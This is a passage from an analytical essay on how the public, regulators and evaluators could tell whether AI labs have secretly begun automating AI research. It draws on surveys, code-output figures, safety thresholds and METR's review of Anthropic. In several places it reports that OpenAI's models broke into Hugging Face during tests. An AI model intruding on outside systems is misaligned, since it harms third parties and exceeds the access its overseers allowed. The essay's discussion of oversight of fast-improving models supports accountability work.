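| Investors want evidence before they pay | Sales of weaker models could cover much of the cost | Well for a lab that is short of money, poorly for one with large revenues |
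| Labs need customers' use to train better models | A lab's own staff and code could supply much of what AI research needs | Better for other kinds of work than for AI research |
| Rivals and foreign spies would find out | They may have no reason to tell anyone else | Well against total secrecy, poorly against keeping the public uninformed |

Data centres are hard to hide too, but they look much the same from above whether they serve customers or research agents.

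The author concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible. That seems about right for total secrecy, since more than two dozen people were willing to discuss unreleased models with Axios in November. But a takeoff could still stay hidden in practice if outsiders heard about it and didn't believe it.

### Why insiders are hard to believe

People in AI have announced or predicted breakthroughs for years, so according to the essay, the public would probably dismiss as more hype a claim that AI is greatly speeding up research. Lermen (2026) collects some recent forecasts from lab leaders. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted an AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen cautions that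 these statements come from commercial labs. Leaders might also make such forecasts whether or not a takeoff had begun.

Suppose at least one employee would publicly announce a takeoff 90% of the time if one were under way, and 60% of the time if not. An observer who starts at 10% should move only to 14% after hearing such an announcement. Now suppose that a leak of dated test scores showing a clear acceleration has a 20% chance of appearing during a takeoff and a 1% chance otherwise. That leak should move the same observer to 69%. (These figures are invented too.)

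Such scores could show that the pace had changed. Records of AI agents carrying out research, or internal messages about the results, would help show why. People can fake documents, so these would be more credible if a second employee on a different team confirmed them, or if they described an unannounced result that the lab later published.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. Taking such a risk is good evidence that an insider is sincere, but much weaker evidence that they have judged the pace of research correctly, because sincere people make mistakes and may see only one team's work.

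### More than a thousand employees at once

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that capabilities might then advance too fast to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

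The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A copy of the list saved that day contained 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*). The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures the open letter had on its first evening with the number of staff on LinkedIn, as Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

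| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind (signatories from all of Google) | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Employees who didn't sign didn't necessarily disagree. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and some staff may not have heard about the statement in time. The list also includes recruiters and sales staff, so not every signatory had inside knowledge of research.

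The statement is strong evidence that many well-placed people at rival companies took a rapid takeoff seriously. So many research leaders signed it that one person's eccentricity or grudge can't explain it. The statement is much weaker evidence that a takeoff had begun, because the signatories endorsed a claim about what might happen soon.

A thousand signatures aren't a thousand independent pieces of evidence, because everyone signed the same text, a week or so after news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Signing also carried little risk for many of them, since both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company had helped shape the statement's language. Outsiders should therefore treat it partly as a statement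 by the companies.

The wording had to be vague to attract so many people. Mowshowitz approved of the compromise, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that phrases such as "may need" played down the danger. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found that the signatories still disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thought a badly planned attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good.

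The personal comments published with the statement were more informative about the pace of research. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that this had "significantly increased our rate of progress". His colleague Alex Cloud had stopped writing code and instead gave Claude high-level instructions for experiments. Another Anthropic employee, Jeremy Hadfield, did not think the pace was dangerous yet but expected it could become so within a couple of years.

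Joseph's comment is about as close to a direct report of a speedup as an outsider could hope to get. He was in a position to know, gave his name, and described both the change and its cause. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks came 100 days later. But Joseph gave no figure, and "significantly" could mean 20% faster or three times as fast. His employer would also soon try to sell shares to the public, so a sceptic could easily have dismissed the comment as marketing.

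Outsiders could learn much more from a joint statement if it included detailed individual estimates and required less agreement among the signatories. For example, 50 research leads could each estimate, without conferring, how much faster their lab's best model had improved in the past three months than a year earlier. If the estimates clustered around three times as fast, that would be far more useful than another thousand signatures on a general warning. The research leads would probably need their employers' permission, though, because few legal protections cover such a statement.

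### What the law protects

Labs require staff to keep their work confidential. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that these agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes or other violations, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. OpenAI let former employee Daniel Kokotajlo keep his shares after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The paper adds that staff at many labs can sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, which gives the company a lot of influence over them.

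California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025, gives whistleblowers some protection. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, such as a large developer's false statement about catastrophic risk. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a serious danger that breaks no law. It is unclear how many people this smaller group includes.

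The danger has to meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

A rapid takeoff might not qualify. Suppose an employee learns that AI has made a lab's research five times faster. The speedup is legal, and the employee may be unable to connect it to a particular incident that could kill 50 people. The employee would have a stronger case if the lab had publicly played down a catastrophic risk by denying the speedup, because any employee could then report a misleading statement.

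The law also bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, according to the text published by CounselStack. This protection does not cover reports to journalists or the public. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act if nobody has broken the law. A report about a takeoff might therefore inform a few officials without prompting action or reaching the public.

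SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, although labs often hire them to test models. The California State Assembly's analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial sum for a frontier lab, but an employee can also sue for damages and recover legal fees.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their boards on the reports every quarter. This could alert directors to a hidden speedup, but it would do little if the board had chosen to keep the speedup secret.

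Senator Chuck Grassley proposed wider protection in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which he introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. An employee worried about a takeoff could meet that test more easily than California's, but would still have to explain why faster research was dangerous. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. However, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill might not protect evaluators hired to test frontier models.

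In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The amendment may still be left out of the final law, because Congress can drop provisions when it combines the two versions. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do so quickly.

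Sayidali and colleagues expect some staff to stay silent even if the amendment passes. The amendment would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but the company could still ask staff to sign one. A US government report in March found that broad, unenforceable agreements still discourage people from speaking, because staff don't know that courts would not enforce them. US financial regulators already treat imposing such an agreement as a violation in itself, and Sayidali and colleagues want the same rule for AI.

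Securities law may protect some staff sooner. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that AI employees can seek protection if a company publicly traded or registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission breaks securities law. If a lab selling shares misled investors about the pace of its research, an employee could report that without proving the research was dangerous.

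OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* points out that any wider law has to leave labs some way to protect trade secrets. This is less of an obstacle to reporting a takeoff than to most technical disclosures, because an employee could tell a regulator how quickly models were improving, and how much of the work AI did, without revealing how the lab trained them.

### Rivals, former staff and spies

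Researchers often move between AI companies, so a lab may learn about a rival's takeoff long before the public does. A new employee who reveals that a rival's agents can run experiments unaided may change the lab's plans, even without handing over documents. Confidentiality terms still bind the employee, and neither company has much reason to publicise what the employee said.

Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date quickly. In a takeoff that doubles in speed every four months, a researcher who leaves eight months in will have seen less than half of the first year's progress. If AI agents replace much of the staff, fewer people will leave with information to share.

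Rivals occasionally reveal what they know about each other when it suits them. The main public estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity came from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. A lab that had fallen behind might expose a competitor's takeoff, or exaggerate one, to bring in regulators, so outsiders would want evidence from somebody with less to gain.

Companies outside the industry can come across a secret model by accident. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped a break-in in July, days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. One of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so outsiders could not have learned of it by watching for new products. Yet Hugging Face could see only an attack, and needed OpenAI to explain what had caused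 it.

Foreign intelligence agencies might learn the most. They can recruit staff or break into computers, and they have reason to look for internal test results as well as methods. But an agency that publicised what it found would risk exposing its source, and its government might prefer to catch up quietly. This weakens the argument that espionage makes secrecy impossible. The Chinese government, and American officials watching its spies, could know about a takeoff while most other governments and the public did not.

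Outsiders might still notice if an informed government suddenly restricted exports, tightened security at a lab or sought urgent talks with a rival power. But such moves can have other causes. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had already released, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls. An informed government might also do nothing for a long time. Moscow had the British report on the atomic bomb for almost a year before Stalin restarted uranium research.

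## What labs report about their own speedup

Lab employees who speak publicly about a speedup rarely give numbers, but the labs sometimes publish them in blog posts, system cards, risk reports and financial filings. Most of these numbers measure labour uplift. Outsiders looking for a takeoff need to know the progress speedup, which is usually a good deal smaller.

### Code, surveys and research tests

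Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before its coding agent launched in February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. That figure includes code from many teams that do no AI research.

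The share of code that AI writes can't go above 100%, so it becomes less informative as automation advances, while code per engineer has no such limit. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its engineers, nearly all of whom used its coding agent Codex, were merging 70% more pull requests (packages of code changes) each week. The two figures aren't comparable, because a pull request can contain any number of lines and OpenAI's figure is much older. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

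In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. A few months earlier, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 had given a median of twice as much. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October 2026, staff who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls put the speedup from the best internal model at 12 times on average.

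The polls covered different groups and asked about different things, so the steep rise in their answers, from two to four to 12, may not reflect a real trend. Enthusiasts are also probably more likely to vote in a Slack poll.

Labs also test their models on research tasks. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Even a real 52-fold speedup of one step might matter little to a whole project. If that step took 10% of the project's time, the project would go only 11% faster.

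Anthropic also tested models' research judgement. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models to suggest the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the human's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. With 129 cases, that improvement is only about two standard errors. Choosing moments when the human did badly also favoured the models. In 127 other cases where the human had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

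Claude agents have also run a whole project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, for $18,000. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

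The CoBench test is closer to daily work at the lab. It measures how often a model can find the cause of a technical problem that Anthropic staff had already solved, excluding problems that Mythos Preview diagnosed reliably. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an internal model known only as Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. OpenAI has used a similar test of 20 internal problems, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day.

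Model 2 scored 12.5 points above Mythos 5 on CoBench but only 1.5 points above it on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz equates that 1.5-point lead to about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and didn't spend much effort on its general skills. If so, a broad index would understate how much the model could speed up the lab.

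### Why staff estimates are unreliable

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or banned AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

The slowdown is out of date because the tools are from the first half of 2025, but it is still relevant that the developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers were wrong by the same factor in March 2026, their uplift would have been about 2.7 instead of four. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies to people who use much better tools every day, but Anthropic cited METR's research when it cautioned that the true uplift was probably somewhat lower than four.

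METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though the uncertainty ranges for both groups included no effect. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment missed some of the work where AI helped most. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it, which makes it harder to check staff's estimates of their own speedup.

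The wording of a survey can also bias its results. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a survey of 16 staff as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people could have chosen that answer while thinking the chance was 45%.

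The survey also told staff that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a safety threshold, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a field of research.

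### From labour uplift to faster progress

Even a perfect measure of labour uplift would not give the progress speedup, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested a rough formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI makes labour four times as productive and the lab has no more R&D compute than it would have had anyway, software progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1.

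The effect on overall capability is even smaller. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, and AI researchers don't make chips arrive faster. If software normally supplies half of the growth in effective compute, as in the table, the overall speedup is the average of 2.1 for software and 1 for training compute, or about 1.6. If software supplies two-thirds, the speedup is about 1.8.

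| Labour uplift | Speedup in software progress | Speedup in overall capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 7.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

Anthropic's March survey therefore suggests that capability was improving about 1.6 times as fast as it would have without AI, or 1.4 times if staff overestimated their uplift as much as METR's developers did. The October Slack polls suggest about 2.5 times.

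Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, from the pace of progress to the labour uplift needed to produce it. To double the pace of overall progress, AI would have to speed up software progress by two to three times. If labour and computing power matter equally, the required labour uplift is the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra adds that a lab moving faster uses up its easy ideas faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace, and could need to be around ten times by now. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the Slack poll results. Both numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which makes the match less impressive.

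All of this assumes that labour and computing power can partly replace each other. If experiments are a hard bottleneck, the exponent on labour should be lower and so should every speedup in the table. Anthropic has already found that human code review is a bottleneck, because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out labour uplift from Anthropic's code output instead of from what staff believed. Kwa's colleagues did not all agree with the result. The simplest version assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that research output is proportional to

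code^½ × other work^½

Eight times as much code and the same amount of other work then give 8^½, or about 2.8 times as much research.

The total uplift depends very little on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would shift their time to other things, and they would have to code about 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code in the time left. But they would also have much more time for everything else, so the total uplift would still be about 2.7.

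The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers with enough data to compare wrote about 1.8 times as many lines of code when they could use AI, with a range from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, eight times as many lines amounts to about 4.4 times as much code, and the uplift falls to 2.1. One reader of Kwa's draft thought AI code might be 1.5 times as long and half of it nearly worthless, which would give an uplift of only 1.6 under the same formula.

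Padding probably can't explain the whole increase. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 times and then eight times that level over the next two quarters. For padding to explain that rise, models would have had to become far wordier within months. Useless code is harder to rule out, since people write more of it when doing so takes almost no effort. Kwa settled on an uplift of around 2.5, which would make software progress about 1.7 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast.

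That estimate leaves out any help AI gives with choosing ideas or analysing results, so the true uplift could be higher. Even so, an outsider who took "eight times as much code" to mean "eight times faster progress" would have greatly overestimated the speedup.

### Safety thresholds based on acceleration

Some labs have promised extra precautions if AI speeds up their research enough. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments, at first described the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in overall capabilities.

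By the formula above, doubling researchers' productivity makes overall progress only 1.2 times as fast, and doubling overall progress would require researchers to be more than seven times as productive.

The policy's July 2026 version sets two conditions, which Cotra summarises:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capability progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
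2. The acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating that R&D, and not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The industry nearly doubled its pace in 2024 without much help from AI, so a comparison with the slower years before that could cause a false alarm. Using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline avoids this, and the second condition gives further protection.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its "Critical" level much higher. One way to reach it was to make a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. By the same rough formula, that would require a labour uplift of more than 50. The framework's lower "High" level was equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework referred to AI progress accelerating substantially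 from historical rates. Outsiders can't easily check whether any of these thresholds has been met, since each depends on internal data and on the company's judgement about what caused a speedup.

A threshold set at full automation would be crossed too late to serve as a warning. METR criticised Anthropic's February report for arguing that risk was low because AI could not do all research work. Progress could still become much faster if AI ran every experiment and humans only chose the direction.

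### The August risk report and the November filing

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and acknowledged signs that AI was accelerating research. Anthropic also disclosed in the report that Model 2 existed and that it did not plan to release it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the company's merged code. The public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

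METR also read a private version, which was much less definite. Brinsa describes its central estimate as just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version.

The public wording was consistent with that central estimate but did not show how close it was to the threshold of two, so a reader could not tell whether Anthropic meant 1.3 or 1.97. The wording also sounded too certain. If the central estimate was 1.95 with a standard error of 0.3 (figures invented for illustration), the chance that the true speedup was above two would be 43%. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

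METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, nearly four months after the period the report covered.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's published speedup estimates moved closer to two over the autumn. Some figures in the table count only the effect of AI, while others seem to count faster progress from any cause.

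| Date in 2026 | Document | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview system card | Well short of a doubling |
| August | Public risk report | Significantly faster, but less than 2 |
| August | Private risk report | Just below 2, possibly above |
| Late September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| By early November | Claude Haiku system card | About 1.7 |
| Early November | Amended share-sale filing | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
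| 10 November | Further amendment | Threshold met, on expected progress |

Anthropic filed for its public share sale on 26 October. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amendment about a week later added new text on AI safety. Cotra quotes the amendment's warning that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. After reading the policy alongside METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put recent progress at about twice the earlier pace, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

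On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing again and announced that it had met the threshold, citing "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because either an observed or an expected doubling meets the threshold. Because it rests on a forecast, the announcement is an earlier warning but a weaker measurement. The forecast would deserve a lot of weight if Anthropic based it on early results from models still in training, which it may have seen, but outsiders can't check it.

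Anthropic's control over METR's published reviews has loosened. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February report and its October review of the August report's chapter on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*), but it removed nothing from either. For the November review of the chapter on automated research, Anthropic could only redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

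### Reasons to overstate or understate

A lab that is selling shares has a reason to make its speedup sound large, especially if its business plan depends on AI that improves AI, as Mowshowitz believes Anthropic's does. Rijo reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, which gave investors reason to ask what its spending would achieve. Anthropic also sells coding agents, and reporting how much of its own code Claude writes helps to advertise them. Seeming to move faster than other labs may also help a lab recruit researchers.

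There are also policy reasons to stress a speedup. *When AI builds itself* argues that the world should have the option to slow AI development, with ways for labs to verify that the others have slowed too. People who want this option have reason to make the need for it sound urgent, even if they sincerely believe it is.

But admitting to a large speedup can also create problems for a lab. Anthropic's policy calls for several precautions by the time it reaches the threshold, including ambitious security research, logging and AI analysis of all critical development work, and systematic tests of its models' alignment. An admission could also bring in regulators, encourage rivals to speed up and strengthen the position of employees who want to stop training. By using the word "yet" in the August report, Anthropic could acknowledge an acceleration without taking on those obligations.

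Outsiders should therefore give more weight to a statement that has a downside for the lab. The November announcement is better evidence than the Slack polls or the code figures because it brought Anthropic's own safety commitments into force. The downside was smaller than it might have been, though, because METR had published its findings five days earlier and denying a speedup would have been awkward. Companies selling shares also list many possible dangers, because investors can sue over a risk that a company left out, so a warning that something "may" happen is weaker evidence than a statement that it has happened.

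A lab can also change the threshold. Mowshowitz expects that if a frontier lab crossed one of its limits in a way that seemed harmless, the lab would rewrite the limit or find a reason to ignore it. Anthropic's clarification in April made its threshold harder to reach than it had seemed to anyone who took it to mean researchers' productivity. The change, which the company described as minor, also made the threshold more relevant to a takeoff. An observer who compares a lab's statements over time has to check that "twice as fast" means the same thing in each.

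## What evaluators with inside access found

Readers of a lab's reports must largely trust its account of its own speedup. An inside-access assessment, in which an outside evaluator studies a lab with access to its non-public data, models and staff, can check some of that account. METR published the most detailed public example, a study of Anthropic, on 5 November 2026.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

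Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic invited METR to review its data and interview its staff while the company was preparing to sell shares. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speedup came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

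Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of its speedup, and forecasts for a future model. METR also reviewed staff numbers, employee surveys and records of how staff used AI.

According to Brinsa, METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Outsiders rarely get these dates. METR could use them to put every model on one timeline, including models Anthropic never released, so release delays did not distort the trend.

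Anthropic could decline individual requests, although Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

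Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information from the published report, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

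### How much faster Anthropic was moving

Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks, such as fixing a program so that it passes a set of tests, have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. A doubling falls short of the several-fold speedup that defines a rapid takeoff, but it could be the start of one.

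The main evidence readers can see comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. For each speedup, the last column of the table shows how long a year of Anthropic's progress would have taken at the earlier pace.

| Estimate | Speedup | Progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 | 23 months |
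| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 months |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 months |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 months |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 24 months |
| Figures that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 | 16 to 36 months |

The 95% interval makes the main result look more certain than it is. It accounts for errors in each model's score but, according to Brinsa, not for the choice of models to include. Taken alone, the interval would imply that an acceleration is almost certain, since even its lower end is well above 1.

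The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from varying the assumption about how difficulty is spread across the test tasks. Suppose an old model solves half the tasks in a test and a new one solves 80%. How much the new model has improved depends on how much harder the extra tasks are. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so readers can't dismiss the low estimates. The newest models also solve so many of the tasks in Anthropic's benchmarks that few hard ones are left to measure them with.

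METR got a lower estimate, 1.4, when it included other developers' models, and it gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case including the rivals' models hides some of Anthropic's real progress. Readers have little basis for choosing between these explanations.

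METR acknowledged that the baseline could also be misleading, because Anthropic might have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Similarly, nostalgebraist argued that Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale training for reasoning. A late start could explain why Anthropic sped up at the end of 2025, but it is a less convincing explanation of why the faster pace would continue for a year.

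### The trend with and without internal models

Before METR's report, outsiders disagreed widely about whether Anthropic had sped up. Todd had calculated that Claude Mythos Preview represented six months of progress in two months, and another analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, estimated a larger jump. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

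| Estimate | Evidence | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Outside analyses of Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | One new model | 3 to more than 4 |
| Epoch's public index, first half of 2026 | All companies' public models | No second acceleration |
| Anthropic's scores on the same index, to mid-2026 | Anthropic's best public models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Greenblatt's expectation for 2026 | Personal judgement | 1.15 to 1.3 |
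| Claude Haiku system card, by early November | Anthropic's index, without the latest internal models | About 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis, 5 November | Anthropic's index, with more internal models | 1.9 |

In the third row, Anthropic's rate of improvement rises from 14 index points per year before November 2025 to between 17 and 23 per year afterwards, depending on which model ends the series. An outsider who followed only Anthropic's public models could have found much of this acceleration by the summer. It did not show up in Epoch's public index because that index tracks the best model from any company. Anthropic could speed up while behind or level with its rivals without changing the industry's record much.

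Including internal models raised the estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9, but it made the acceleration much harder to dismiss as a one-off jump. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with little change in pace before or after it. That explanation no longer works once the later internal models are included. They could make this difference without being far ahead of the public models because they extended the trend by several months.

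A simplified example shows why a few extra months can matter so much. Suppose a lab either doubled its pace in October 2025 or made a single discovery in April 2026 that moved it six months ahead of its old trend. In April 2026, its newest model is six months ahead of that trend in both cases. By October 2026, the lab is 12 months ahead if its pace doubled, but still only six months ahead if it made the single discovery.

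An outsider who gets models four months late sees June's model in October. That model is eight months ahead if the pace doubled, or six months ahead if it didn't. Scores typically vary by one or two months of progress, so the outsider could easily confuse the two cases. An evaluator inside the lab would see a six-month difference between them.

Inside access also let METR test one of the main rival explanations, Todd's suggestion that the jump at Mythos Preview could have come from an unusually large increase in training compute. METR saw the training records and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Outsiders could not have reached that conclusion from satellite images or the model's price.

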